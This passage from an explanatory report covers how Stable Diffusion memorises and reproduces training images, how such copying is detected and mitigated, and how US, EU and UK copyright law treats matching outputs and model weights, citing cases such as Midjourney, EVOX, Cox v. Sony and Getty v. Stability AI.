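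A second account concerns the form in which the prompt reaches the model. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text encoder always receives 77 tokens. The program puts an end marker after a short prompt and fills the remaining places, the padding, with more copies of the same marker. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, changed parts of this input for 458 memorised prompts and compared the results with the original generations using SSCD:

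| Change | Similarity to original generation |
|---|---|
| Blank out the first end marker after encoding | 0.95 |
| Blank out the prompt's words after encoding | 0.42 |
| Blank out the padding after encoding | 0.07 |
| Pad with exclamation marks before encoding | 0.14 |

The words in a prompt matter less than one would expect, because the encoder has already combined their meaning in the end marker and its copies. Every memorised prompt reported earlier was shorter than 40 tokens, which leaves more than 30 places for these copies.

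Stable Diffusion 2.1 pads with a neutral token instead. Kim and No argue that this, rather than the removal of duplicates, is the main reason it produces almost no exact copies. Their experiments show that the padding carries the signal for recall in version 1.4, but not that it caused the memorisation during training. Version 2.1 also has a different text encoder and different training data, so isolating the effect of the padding would require training the same model on the same data with each kind of padding.

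### Why templates survive deduplication

Removing duplicates from the training data should reduce exact copying, because the model then sees the same image-caption pair less often. Webster found far fewer exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed duplicates, than from version 1, but the number of template copies fell by only about half.

Deduplication usually compares whole pictures, so it can miss versions of a template that differ over only part of their area. Suppose a carpet covers 30% of a furniture photograph. Changing its colour from dark to light changes about 19 of the 64 bits in a simple perceptual hash, so a program that treats pictures as duplicates when at most eight bits differ would keep both versions. If a shop offers the carpet in 40 shades, the model may be trained on the same sofa and wall 40 times even after deduplication. Webster's counts support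 this explanation, because the template images had relatively few whole-picture duplicates.

A looser threshold would remove more templates. Webster suggests SemDeDup, which compares pictures by meaning and can discard about half of an earlier LAION dataset without reducing the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on the rest. But a loose threshold can also discard different photographs of the same subject, and experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest that such variety protects against memorisation.

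*Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* recommends giving near-duplicates new captions instead of removing them. A false match then does less harm, because the developer loses a caption rather than a picture. New captions might not be enough for templates, though, because even varied captions would have to mention the sofa or the carpet.

Small edits to the copies of an image don't prevent memorisation. In the flow-matching experiments, copies with different brightness, contrast or pixel noise contributed about as much to memorisation as exact copies. Deduplication by file hash would leave all the edited copies in the data.

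### Detecting recall without a reference image

Because a memorised prompt changes the denoising process itself, a developer can look for recall without searching the training data. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured how hard the prompt pulls on the prediction:

pull = average over the steps of ‖prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt‖

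A memorised prompt has a stronger pull on the image than an ordinary one because it must produce the same picture from any starting noise, while an ordinary prompt leaves much of the picture to the noise. According to Kim and colleagues, this shows up early because the difference between the model's predictions with and without the memorised prompt is, at the first step, roughly the training image minus the average image.

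Wen and colleagues detected 94.4% of memorised prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, using one generation per prompt and only the first ten steps. The older method, which checks whether finished pictures repeat one another, detected 26.6% with pixel distances and 53.0% with SSCD. The older check used 32 pictures per prompt, far fewer than the 500 in Carlini and colleagues' search.

The same measure can show which words trigger the copy. Wen and colleagues calculated how much each token would have to change to weaken the prompt's influence on the image. For a prompt naming Hokusai's *Great Wave*, changing the two most important tokens removed the likeness, while larger changes to the other tokens did not.

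Other detectors use attention, the weights that link parts of the picture to parts of the prompt. Jie Ren and colleagues (2024) found that memorised prompts concentrate attention on a few tokens. A third group of methods uses the shape of the model's probability distribution, which has a sharp peak at a memorised image but a broader peak covering many pictures for an ordinary prompt.

Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, combine the pull with its direction. Near a memorised image, the prompt should push the same way as the prediction without a prompt, since both lead to that image. Their score is

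γ₁ × cosine similarity between the pull and the prediction without prompt + γ₂ × size of the pull

where γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. They calculate the direction with the network set to the lowest noise level and the size with it set to the highest, but feed it pure noise both times. The method therefore needs no denoising at all. The table shows the share of memorised prompts that four methods detected at a false positive rate of 1%, with one starting noise per prompt:

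| Signal | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 11.6% | 0% |
| Size of the pull | 89.6% | 73.9% |
| Sharpness of the peak | 90.8% | 74.0% |
| Size and direction of the pull | 93.5% | 79.1% |

All four did worse on version 2.0, probably because most of its known copies are templates. Wen and colleagues had already noticed that templates produce a weaker pull than exact copies.

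Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, started from the observation that memorised pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 often look damaged, with overly sharp edges or broken textures. They traced the damage to unusually large changes between denoising steps. Their detector compares the size of each change with its normal range:

score at a step = |size of change − normal mean| / normal standard deviation

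If the change at some step is normally 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a change of 12 gets a score of 4. Whether the prompt counts as memorised depends on its highest score over all steps. Huang and colleagues estimated the normal range from only 50 ordinary prompts.

With one generation per prompt and all the denoising steps, the newer method detected 90.4% of memorised prompts at a 1% false positive rate, and Wen and colleagues' measure detected 91.4%. With eight generations, the newer method detected 99.2% and Wen and colleagues' measure detected 98.8%, a difference of two prompts in 500. The newer method's advantage is that it can correct a generation while it is under way. In the same test, the attention method detected 62.2% with one generation, compared with 11.6% in the table above, because it could follow the denoising process.

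### The 500 prompts behind the results

Reference-free detectors run without training images, but researchers need those images to check whether the detectors work. Wen, Huang, Asthana and their colleagues all tested Stable Diffusion 1 on the same 500 prompts, which Webster had collected by comparing generations with LAION images. There are only 219 prompts for version 2.0. Any mistakes in those comparisons carry over into the detectors' scores.

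Kim and No found that Webster had assigned a type of copying to only 345 of the 500 prompts, and had labelled 86 as producing an exact copy of the image paired with the caption. Some of the 500 produce a copy only with certain seeds, and others produce badly damaged pictures or match an unexpected training image. A detector that doesn't flag such a prompt may therefore be correct about that particular generation.

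Researchers usually assume that the model hasn't memorised the ordinary prompts, so some of the supposed false alarms could be real copies. In the study of 100,000 user prompts, 1.2% of the generations had a match above 0.5. At that rate, 500 ordinary prompts would produce about six candidate copies, more than the five alarms that a 1% false positive rate allows.

Many of the memorised prompts are also product captions, while the ordinary ones come from prompt galleries, photo descriptions and GPT-4, so a detector could partly be responding to the type of text rather than to memorisation. Captions from the same shops would be a harder and more informative control, if they were chosen because they don't lead to copies.

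High scores on this benchmark are good evidence that recall leaves a trace in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They are much weaker evidence about current generators, for which no comparable set of labelled prompts exists. The detectors also need the model's internal predictions, which outsiders can't obtain from a closed service.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if memorised prompts are rare. Suppose 0.03% of prompts are memorised, the rate from the large extraction search, and a detector catches 95% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. For a million prompts, this gives:

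| | Memorised | Not memorised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 285 | 9,997 | 10,282 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 989,703 | 989,718 |
| Total | 300 | 999,700 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,282 alarms, 285, or about 3%, are correct. If 1% of prompts were memorised, 49% of alarms would be correct. The true rate of memorised prompts in ordinary use is unknown, so nobody can say how far to trust an alarm without checking it.

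At the 0.03% rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.03% for half of the alarms to be correct. Current tests are too small to confirm this. Five false alarms among 500 ordinary prompts could mean a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%. To show that the rate is below 0.03%, an evaluator would need to test roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts with no false alarms.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the detector is used. If the program only adjusts the generation slightly after an alarm, a false alarm gives one user a slightly different picture. If an evaluator wants to report a copy, the detector can narrow a million prompts down to 10,000, but somebody still has to compare the resulting pictures with reference images.

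### Judging whether a fix works

Developers can try to prevent copying by changing the training data, the weights or the generation process. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) changes the generation process to keep memorised content out of the pictures, though that content may remain in the weights. Researchers usually test such a fix by generating pictures with and without it from prompts known to reproduce memorised images, then comparing both sets with the training images.

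In the experiments on 10,000 LAION images, changing the captions lowered the replication score considerably. For images repeated with their captions, training with 20 extra captions per image reduced the score from 0.663 to 0.470, while adding random words to the prompt during generation reduced it only to 0.555. Chen and colleagues point out that such changes to the prompt often make pictures worse or less faithful to the request.

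A low similarity score is not enough to show that a generator works well, since one that returned random static would also score low. Researchers therefore also report a CLIP score, which measures how well the picture fits the prompt, and some measure of picture quality. But Huang and colleagues warn that a generator can get a high CLIP score by copying, because a perfect copy of a training image usually fits its caption very well.

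Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare fixes for memorisation at equal similarity to the training images in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*. Their own method spreads attention over neighbouring words, then strengthens the words of the prompt and weakens the padding. At an average SSCD score of 0.2265, it had a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, of 0.2731, against 0.2647 for a method that adjusts the starting noise. Comparing methods this way is fairer than using a single score, but a set of images that averages 0.2265 can still include copies. If 10% of the pictures scored 0.95 and the rest 0.146, the average would be almost the same.

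The choice of reference image matters too. Kim and No report that their fix lowered the SSCD score to 0.08, but they compared the new pictures with the model's original generations instead of the training images. If an original generation scored 0.9 against its training image, a new picture that scored 0.08 against that generation could still score as high as 0.51 against the training image. This is unlikely, but comparing the new pictures directly with the training images would rule it out.

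A fix can also lower the score while the copied content stays recognisable. Mirroring alone can push a copy below the usual SSCD threshold of 0.5, so a program that simply flipped every picture could pass for a successful fix. A fix might also change the background but leave a copied character in place. In a related failure, the structure of the training image remained when Huang and colleagues applied only part of their correction to strongly memorised prompts. Their full method left no picture above 0.5, but they still consider it essential to look at the resulting pictures.

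Testing only known prompts can also miss copies that other prompts produce. Midjourney blocked prompts containing "Afghan" to prevent likenesses of a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl, but Wen and colleagues note that other wording could still produce them. An evaluator should therefore search for new prompts after applying a fix. They should also compare separate regions as well as whole pictures, and have people inspect a sample from below the threshold.

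## When a matching output infringes copyright

A confirmed match is a fact about two pictures, whereas infringement is a legal conclusion. In the United States, the owner of a copied picture has to establish three things:

1. The owner holds a valid copyright in the picture.
2. The defendant copied it in fact, rather than arriving at something similar independently.
3. The two pictures are substantially similar in their protected expression, meaning the creative choices that copyright covers, as opposed to ideas, facts and common conventions.

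Even then, the defendant can win with a defence such as fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. The owner also has to sue someone who is legally responsible, which could be the user who typed the prompt, the company that runs the generator, or both.

### What a similarity score adds at each step

A similarity score can't help with the first step, because it doesn't show whether the reference image is still under copyright or whether the person complaining owns it. For American works, the owner normally has to register the copyright before suing. An evaluator can help with this step only by recording where each matched image came from, who made it and when.

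Similarity scores are most useful for proving copying in fact. Copyright owners seldom have direct evidence of copying, so courts let them show that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities suggest copying. For an image generator, access usually means that the picture was in the training data. An entry in LAION-5B supports this, although it doesn't prove that the developer downloaded the file. If two works are so alike that independent creation is implausible, a court can infer copying without separate proof of access. The generated portrait of Ann Graham Lotz would probably meet that standard.

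How strongly a match supports copying depends on a ratio:

strength of a match = chance of the match if the model copied / chance of the match if it did not

An evaluator can use known copies to estimate the chance that a copy would get a given similarity score, and control pictures to estimate the chance that an independently made picture would. For a plain blue sky, the ratio of the two chances may be close to 1 even if the score is high.

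At the third step, a score can mislead because pixel distances and descriptors don't separate a photographer's lighting, which copyright can protect, from the shape of the mountain, which it doesn't. Federal courts in California use a two-part test. The first part compares only the protected elements, and experts may testify about it. In the second, jurors decide without expert help whether an ordinary person would find the works similar as a whole. A score could support an expert's testimony in the first part if the evaluator computed it on the protected elements, but no threshold can replace the jurors' judgement in the second.

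Strong evidence of access doesn't make up for weak similarity. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the federal appeals court for the western states abandoned a rule that had required less similarity when access was clearer. Copying can also fall short of infringement. In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), a photographer sued Nike over its version of his famous picture of Michael Jordan leaping towards a basketball hoop. The same court presumed that Nike had copied the picture, but dismissed the claim because Nike had taken the idea of the leap and not the photographer's particular pose, setting and composition.

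### A painting, a character and a landmark

Three generated pictures show how differently the steps can turn out:

| | Near-copy of Hokusai's *Great Wave* | Darth Vader in a new scene | Landmark, similar to an existing photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid copyright | None in the print | Yes, in the character | Yes, in the photograph |
| Copying in fact | Strongly supported by a close match | Supported by recognisable details | Weakly supported by a high score |
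| Similar in protected expression | No, because nothing is protected | Probably | Only if the photographer's own choices match |

The generated wave could have a pixel distance of almost zero from the reference image and still not infringe copyright, because the original print is in the public domain. The owner of the file that the model learned from usually wouldn't have a claim either. In *Bridgeman v. Corel* (1999), a federal court in New York held that a faithful photograph of a public-domain painting is not original enough to have its own copyright. The owner might have a claim if the generated picture also reproduced something the photographer had added, such as an arrangement of objects around the print.

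Copyright can cover a character itself, so an image of Darth Vader may infringe even when a pixel test and SSCD both find no match. Under *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of the Batmobile, a protected character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable wherever it appears and be especially distinctive. Darth Vader would almost certainly qualify, and an image of him in a new pose still shows the helmet, mask and armour. A vision-language model may recognise a character, but that doesn't establish that the version shown is under copyright. The 1928 version of Mickey Mouse has been in the US public domain since 2024, while some later versions are still under copyright, so an evaluator has to check which version's features the generated image has.

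A high score is least informative for landmarks, because different photographs of the same building can score highly too. In the United States, anyone may photograph a building that is visible from a public place, but the photographer's copyright covers choices such as the framing, the moment and the light. As with the press photographs taken against one backdrop, the natural control is other people's pictures from the same viewpoint. If the generated image has the same passing clouds and the same pedestrian in mid-step as one photograph, the model probably copied that photograph, including some of the photographer's expression.

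A model can therefore memorise a picture without anyone infringing a copyright, and an output can infringe without closely matching any one training image.

### Midjourney's training data as a reference set

The largest American case about image generators concerns characters, including Superman, Bugs Bunny, Bart Simpson and Darth Vader. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, Warner Bros. sued later that year, and the federal court in Los Angeles combined the suits. The first complaint, *Midjourney Lawsuit* (2025), accuses the company of direct infringement, meaning that it copied the works itself, and secondary infringement, meaning that it is liable for copying by its users.

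Outside researchers have never been able to search Midjourney's training data, but the studios will be able to. On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement on how Midjourney must hand the data over. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) gives its main terms:

- Midjourney must identify every storage location that holds pictures or videos used to train image models 4 to 8 and its video model.
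- It must copy everything, including captions, metadata and any stored descriptors, to cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control.
- A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that the company left nothing out, and the studios may question that person.

With this material, the experts can use Midjourney's training captions as prompts, count how often a film still occurs, and look for the source of a suspicious background. The sworn declaration also makes a failed search more informative, although a search can miss cropped and mirrored copies even when the reference set is complete.

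The data will probably be more useful for showing which works the company used and how closely the models reproduce them than for proving access, which is hard to dispute when a generator draws Bart Simpson on request. This affects the money at stake because US law sets statutory damages for each infringed work, however many copies the defendant made. The amount is normally between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A court would count one work if 100 generations all matched the same film still, but could count 100 if each matched a different, separately protected still. Whether an evaluator counts generations or source images can therefore have large legal consequences.

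The data can't show whether a generated picture copies too much protected expression, whether the training was fair use, or who is responsible for what users make.

### Only a "look"? Car photographs and book covers

In July 2026, EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, sued Stability AI, Runway AI, Hugging Face and DeviantArt. EVOX says about 104,000 of its photographs were in the LAION datasets used to train Stable Diffusion. On 12 October, three of the defendants asked the court to dismiss the claims. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Stability argues that the outputs share only a photographic "look" with EVOX's work: white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. The court has not ruled, and a hearing is scheduled for 11 January 2027.

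The argument has a solid basis in law. Copyright doesn't protect the practice of photographing cars from the front corner against white. In *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits* (2003), the Ninth Circuit compared two photographers' pictures of the same vodka bottle and held that only a virtually identical picture would infringe, because any plain product shot of that bottle would look much the same. EVOX can reply that if an output has the same reflections along the door, the same turn of the wheels and the same shadow under the bumper as one of its photographs, it matches that particular photograph and not only the conventions of car photography.

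Similarity scores could help decide between these accounts if the evaluator used another studio's photographs of the same car, from the same angle, as controls.

A match is also weaker evidence of copying when it comes from searching a catalogue as large as EVOX's. Suppose a measure catches 80% of copies and wrongly matches one in a million pairs of a new car picture and an EVOX photograph. If the photograph was chosen before the test, a match is 0.8 / 0.000001, or 800,000, times as likely for a copy as for a new picture. If the evaluator searches all 104,000 photographs and reports the best match, about 10% of new pictures will match something by chance, assuming that the errors are independent. A match is then only about 8 times as likely for a copy. EVOX would have much better evidence if it first asked for a particular model and year, and the generator returned the catalogue photograph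 of that car.

Stability's other arguments don't depend on likeness. It says the claim about training came too late, because Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public by October 2022 and copyright owners have three years to sue. That defence is weaker against claims over recent outputs, since each new act of infringement starts its own three-year period under the Supreme Court's decision in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014). Stability also argues that generating a new picture without EVOX's watermark doesn't count as removing the watermark. Runway and DeviantArt add that they did not train the model.

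*Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations* (Weld, 2025) reported that a freelance artist who had made cover art for the novelist Sandra Brown accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to make new covers derived from it. In July 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers. The title of Law360's report, *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, suggests that he may get another chance. Proof that someone had put his covers into a generator would not have been enough, because it would have established only copying in fact, not substantial similarity. New York judges can compare the pictures themselves at this early stage, so a case like this may end before an expert presents any similarity scores.

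### Fair use of the training picture and of the output

US courts weigh four factors when a defendant claims fair use: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They apply these factors to each use separately, so they may reach different conclusions about the copies a developer makes for training and a copy the generator produces.

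Developers' case is strongest for training. They argue that a model learns from millions of pictures in order to make new ones, and that most of what it makes resembles no particular original. Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs. Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025) reports that Midjourney, in its answer to the studios, argued that the law has to allow limited use of copyrighted material for new technologies. The company also says that unlicensed training is customary in the industry. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) describes the company's attempt to get documents about the studios' own use of AI, which it believes would show that they do the same thing. The studios' lead lawyer calls this a "fishing expedition". If the documents confirmed Midjourney's suspicion, it would be awkward for the studios to condemn the practice, but it could still be unlawful.

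A copyright owner's case is strongest when an output replaces the original. A company that receives a near-copy of a stock photograph, for example, has no reason to buy a licence for the photograph. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a magazine licence for Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which was based on a photograph. The purpose of the use, one of the factors in fair use, favoured the photographer because both pictures served to illustrate magazine articles about Prince. The Court ruled only on that licence, not on other uses such as showing the portrait in a museum. A comparison test can measure how much of a reference image an output reproduces, but not how the user then used the output.

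Copying tests can also affect whether a court finds that training infringes copyright. When a group of authors sued Meta over its language models, the court ruled for Meta in 2025, partly because the authors had no evidence that the models could reproduce substantial portions of their books. Outputs typically stopped at excerpts of around 50 words, according to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* reports that Judge Vince Chhabria stressed that the ruling did not make such training lawful and blamed the authors' arguments and evidence. Copyright owners who can extract whole photographs from an image generator would have evidence that those authors lacked.

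The US Copyright Office takes a similar view of outputs in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in pre-publication form in May 2025. The Office argues that training for research or analysis is likely to be fair use, but that using vast numbers of works commercially to make competing content goes beyond it, especially if the developer obtained the works illegally. It also counts effective limits on a model's ability to output protected material in the developer's favour. The report doesn't bind the courts, but it gives developers a reason to measure copying before and after they add a filter.

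### Who makes the copy?

Developers often argue that their users make the pictures. In the United States, direct infringement requires some act that causes the copying, and courts have sometimes found that the customer performed that act. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), an appeals court held that a cable company's customers, not the company, made the recordings when they pressed a button on a remote video recorder. On this reasoning, the person who types "Yoda with a lightsaber" makes the picture.

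Owners can reply that the cable customer chose an existing programme, whereas a prompt contains hardly any of what appears in the picture. If the user types only a name, the model supplies the ears, the robe and the face. The argument that the user made the copy is much stronger when the user uploads a photograph and asks for a small change, because the expression then comes from the upload. This gives evaluators another reason to record whether a copied element was in the input.

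If the user is the direct infringer, the company can still be secondarily liable. Vicarious liability applies when the company has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it. Contributory liability applies to someone who helps others infringe, but the Supreme Court narrowed it sharply in *Cox v. Sony* on 25 March 2026. Copyright owners had won $1 billion from an internet provider over its subscribers' file-sharing, and the justices unanimously overturned the result. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a provider is now contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, which the owner must prove by showing that the provider either actively induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

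For over 50 years, appeals courts had instead asked whether the defendant knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the seven-justice majority seemingly rejected that standard, while the other two justices would have kept a narrower version. The Court did not rule on vicarious liability.

Under the older standard, a company might have been liable if a copyright owner sent it test results proving that its generator reproduced certain photographs and it failed to act. After *Cox*, knowledge and a failure to act are no longer enough for contributory liability. The New York Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI in June 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). In August, a judge refused to let the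 Times and the Daily News add a new theory against Microsoft, according to the same blog's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

Such claims can still survive an early motion. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes one against the chip maker NVIDIA that did. The plaintiffs allege that NVIDIA's toolkit for building language models included scripts for downloading a dataset that contained their books. The court focused on those scripts rather than on the toolkit as a whole, which suggests that particular features matter. For an image generator, a button that added a named cartoon character to any scene would be better evidence of tailoring than a general ability to draw cartoons.

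In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to reject the studios' contributory claim, arguing that there was no evidence that it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026). The studios allege that a short prompt can produce one of their characters even if it doesn't name the character, and that Midjourney uses many such pictures to attract customers, as Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* summarises. If the advertising allegation is true, it is better evidence of inducement than any similarity score, because it concerns what the company did to encourage users.

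The studios also object that the motion doesn't address vicarious liability, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney sells subscriptions and has blocked certain prompts, so the studios can point to a financial interest and some ability to control what users make. Midjourney replied that nothing in the complaints amounts to the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement that the Supreme Court requires, as MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) reports. Judge John Kronstadt had not ruled on the motion by mid-October. Even if he grants it, the direct infringement claim will remain.

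Both kinds of secondary liability require a user who infringes. In *Sony v. Universal*, the 1984 case about Betamax video recorders, the Supreme Court held that recording a broadcast at home to watch later was fair use. A company could similarly argue that someone who makes a picture of a cartoon character for a child's bedroom wall does not infringe. Copyright owners would answer that, unlike a delayed television programme, a new picture of the character is a product they sell.

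### Rare malfunctions and unusual prompts

Developers also argue that copying is a malfunction. In *OpenAI and journalism* (2024), its public reply to the New York Times, OpenAI called the repetition of training text a rare bug that it was working to eliminate. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to Rule on AI Chatbots and Copyright*, Google has argued in a European case that any likeness between its chatbot's answers and a publisher's articles is incidental or the result of hallucination. Research on image generators gives this argument some support, since Carlini and colleagues rarely got a near-copy even from the most repeated captions.

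Copyright owners reply that infringement does not require intent or frequency. A printer who accidentally includes one protected photograph in a book of 10,000 has still copied that photograph. A low rate can also produce many copies, because large services make billions of pictures. Both points are correct, but rarity makes intent harder to prove, which matters after *Cox*, and it can affect whether training was fair use and how broad a court order should be.

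The second objection is that testers provoke the copies. OpenAI accused the New York Times of manipulating prompts to make its model repeat articles. A defendant in a case over the video generator Hailuo AI goes further, arguing that the 52 videos Disney complains about do not infringe because Disney made them and an owner cannot infringe its own copyright, according to AI Law Wiki's *Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026). If courts agreed, an owner's tests could still show what a generator can produce, but the outputs would not count as infringements.

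Copyright owners can cite *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), in which a photography company sent an investigator to order copies of its portraits from a photo laboratory. An appeals court treated the copies as infringing because the investigator was trying to stop the laboratory's copying, not license it. Whether the same reasoning applies to an image generator depends partly on whether the company behind the generator or the user makes the copy.

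For secondary liability, the objection is much stronger. In 2025, a court dismissed music publishers' secondary claims against Anthropic over song lyrics, with permission to amend, because it was not enough to allege that unidentified users might ask for lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). An owner therefore needs evidence of what people other than its own testers received. The best source is the company's logs. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Similar records from an image generator would let an evaluator measure copying in real use instead of guessing which prompts are typical.

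Some prompts weaken the evidence more than others. Using a 60-word caption from the training data supports the developer's complaint that the tester was trying to make the model copy. That complaint has no such support when the prompt is "Blue Unisex T-Shirt", one of the phrases Yarkoni and colleagues used to generate shop templates. A prompt that names Darth Vader falls in between, because the user asked for the character but supplied none of the drawing.

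### What providers must do in Europe

A European Union case could give providers more responsibility than *Cox* does. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot, in the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the judges, recommended how they should decide it. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) deals with text, and with articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web when a user asks a question. Like Company relies on a special right of press publishers, not on copyright, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*.

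Szpunar advised that retrieving an article for an answer can infringe this right if the chatbot gets around a paywall or another effective barrier. Repeating the facts is allowed, but an answer can infringe if it recognisably reuses so much of the article's form of expression that readers no longer need the original. The publisher's only example, about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, probably doesn't meet this test. Gemini's summary described a pool, gave its dimensions and mentioned public criticism, none of which was in the article.

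Szpunar proposed that a provider should be liable if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a separate right, over making articles available to the public, is normally infringed only if the expression is systematically recognisable in the answers. One striking match would not show this, so an evaluator would have to ask many ordinary questions and report how often the expression came back.

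The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they follow it, the closest parallel for pictures would be a generator that searches the web and pastes a photograph into its output. A copy reproduced from training data raises different questions, including whether the model itself contains a copy, which the English case *Getty Images v. Stability AI* addressed. But the proposed rule on responsibility would make the quality of a provider's safeguards important evidence. Under *Cox*, by contrast, failing to prevent infringement does not by itself make a provider contributorily liable.

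The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, already asks for such safeguards. The code is voluntary. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to:

- take appropriate and proportionate technical measures to keep their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way;
- forbid infringing uses in their terms, or warn against them in the documentation of open-source models;
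- name a contact to whom owners can send complaints.

The promises apply whether a company uses the model in its own product or supplies it to others. Under the Commission's guidelines, large text-to-image models can count as general-purpose AI, so the chapter is relevant to image generators as well as chatbots. The chapter sets no similarity threshold or maximum copying rate, and it doesn't require signatories to publish test results. A company could report that its filter blocks exact copies while characters and shop templates still get through, and outsiders would have no agreed way to judge whether that was proportionate.

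## Whether the model itself contains a copy

A filter can stop a copied picture from reaching users, but it leaves the weights unchanged. If the weights legally contain a copy, a developer may infringe copyright by making the model or giving it to others, even if no user ever sees a match. In the United States, as Lemley and Cooper explain, making such a model would be direct infringement, and so would copying it, for example by downloading it to a company's server. Fair use could still be a defence. The question matters most for open models such as Stable Diffusion, whose developers give the weights to anyone.

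In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave seemingly opposite answers, within a week of each other, on whether a model itself contains a copy. One case concerned an image generator and the other a chatbot, but the more important difference is what the copyright owners tried to prove.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other customers, accused Stability AI of using millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped most of its case shortly before closing arguments. The High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) lists three abandoned claims:

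- Getty dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.
- It dropped the claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples, which gave Getty most of what it could have won.
- Its claim about database rights depended on the other two.

The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an infringing copy. Under UK law, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty's argument had four steps:

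1. An article can be intangible, like a file of weights.
2. Training the weights involved copying Getty's photographs onto the computers that did the training.
3. Doing this in the UK without permission would have infringed copyright.
4. The weights are therefore an infringing copy, whether or not they contain any of the photographs.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted the first step, because the law protects electronic copies in any storage medium. She rejected the last step, holding that an infringing copy has to be a copy for at least a moment. In *Sony v. Ball* (2004), a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held Sony's data. Training on Getty's photographs had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but in her view the weights had never contained a photograph.

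According to TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a sentence from the ruling that describes Stable Diffusion as a model "which does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works" spread widely on social media. That description depends on what Getty had conceded and is not a technical finding that the model has memorised nothing. Getty did not claim that the weights reproduced any of its photographs, and the judge saw no evidence that the model had memorised one. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion doesn't store its training data, but also that it can produce images nearly identical to training images. The parties also agreed, in a technical summary, that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some of them to memorise individual ones.

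The court therefore didn't have to decide what would follow if an owner had extracted a photograph from the model. Getty may have relied on how Stability made the weights because that argument covered every Getty picture in the training data, while a claim based on memorisation would have covered only the pictures Getty could extract.

The judge also said that if Getty had been right about the law, downloading the weights would have counted as importing them. People in the UK had downloaded some versions perhaps millions of times. Using the model through Stability's website, DreamStudio, would not have counted, because the servers were abroad. On that view, a developer could face this kind of liability for offering weights for download, but not for running the same weights overseas and sending users only the pictures.

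### Generated watermarks and the appeal

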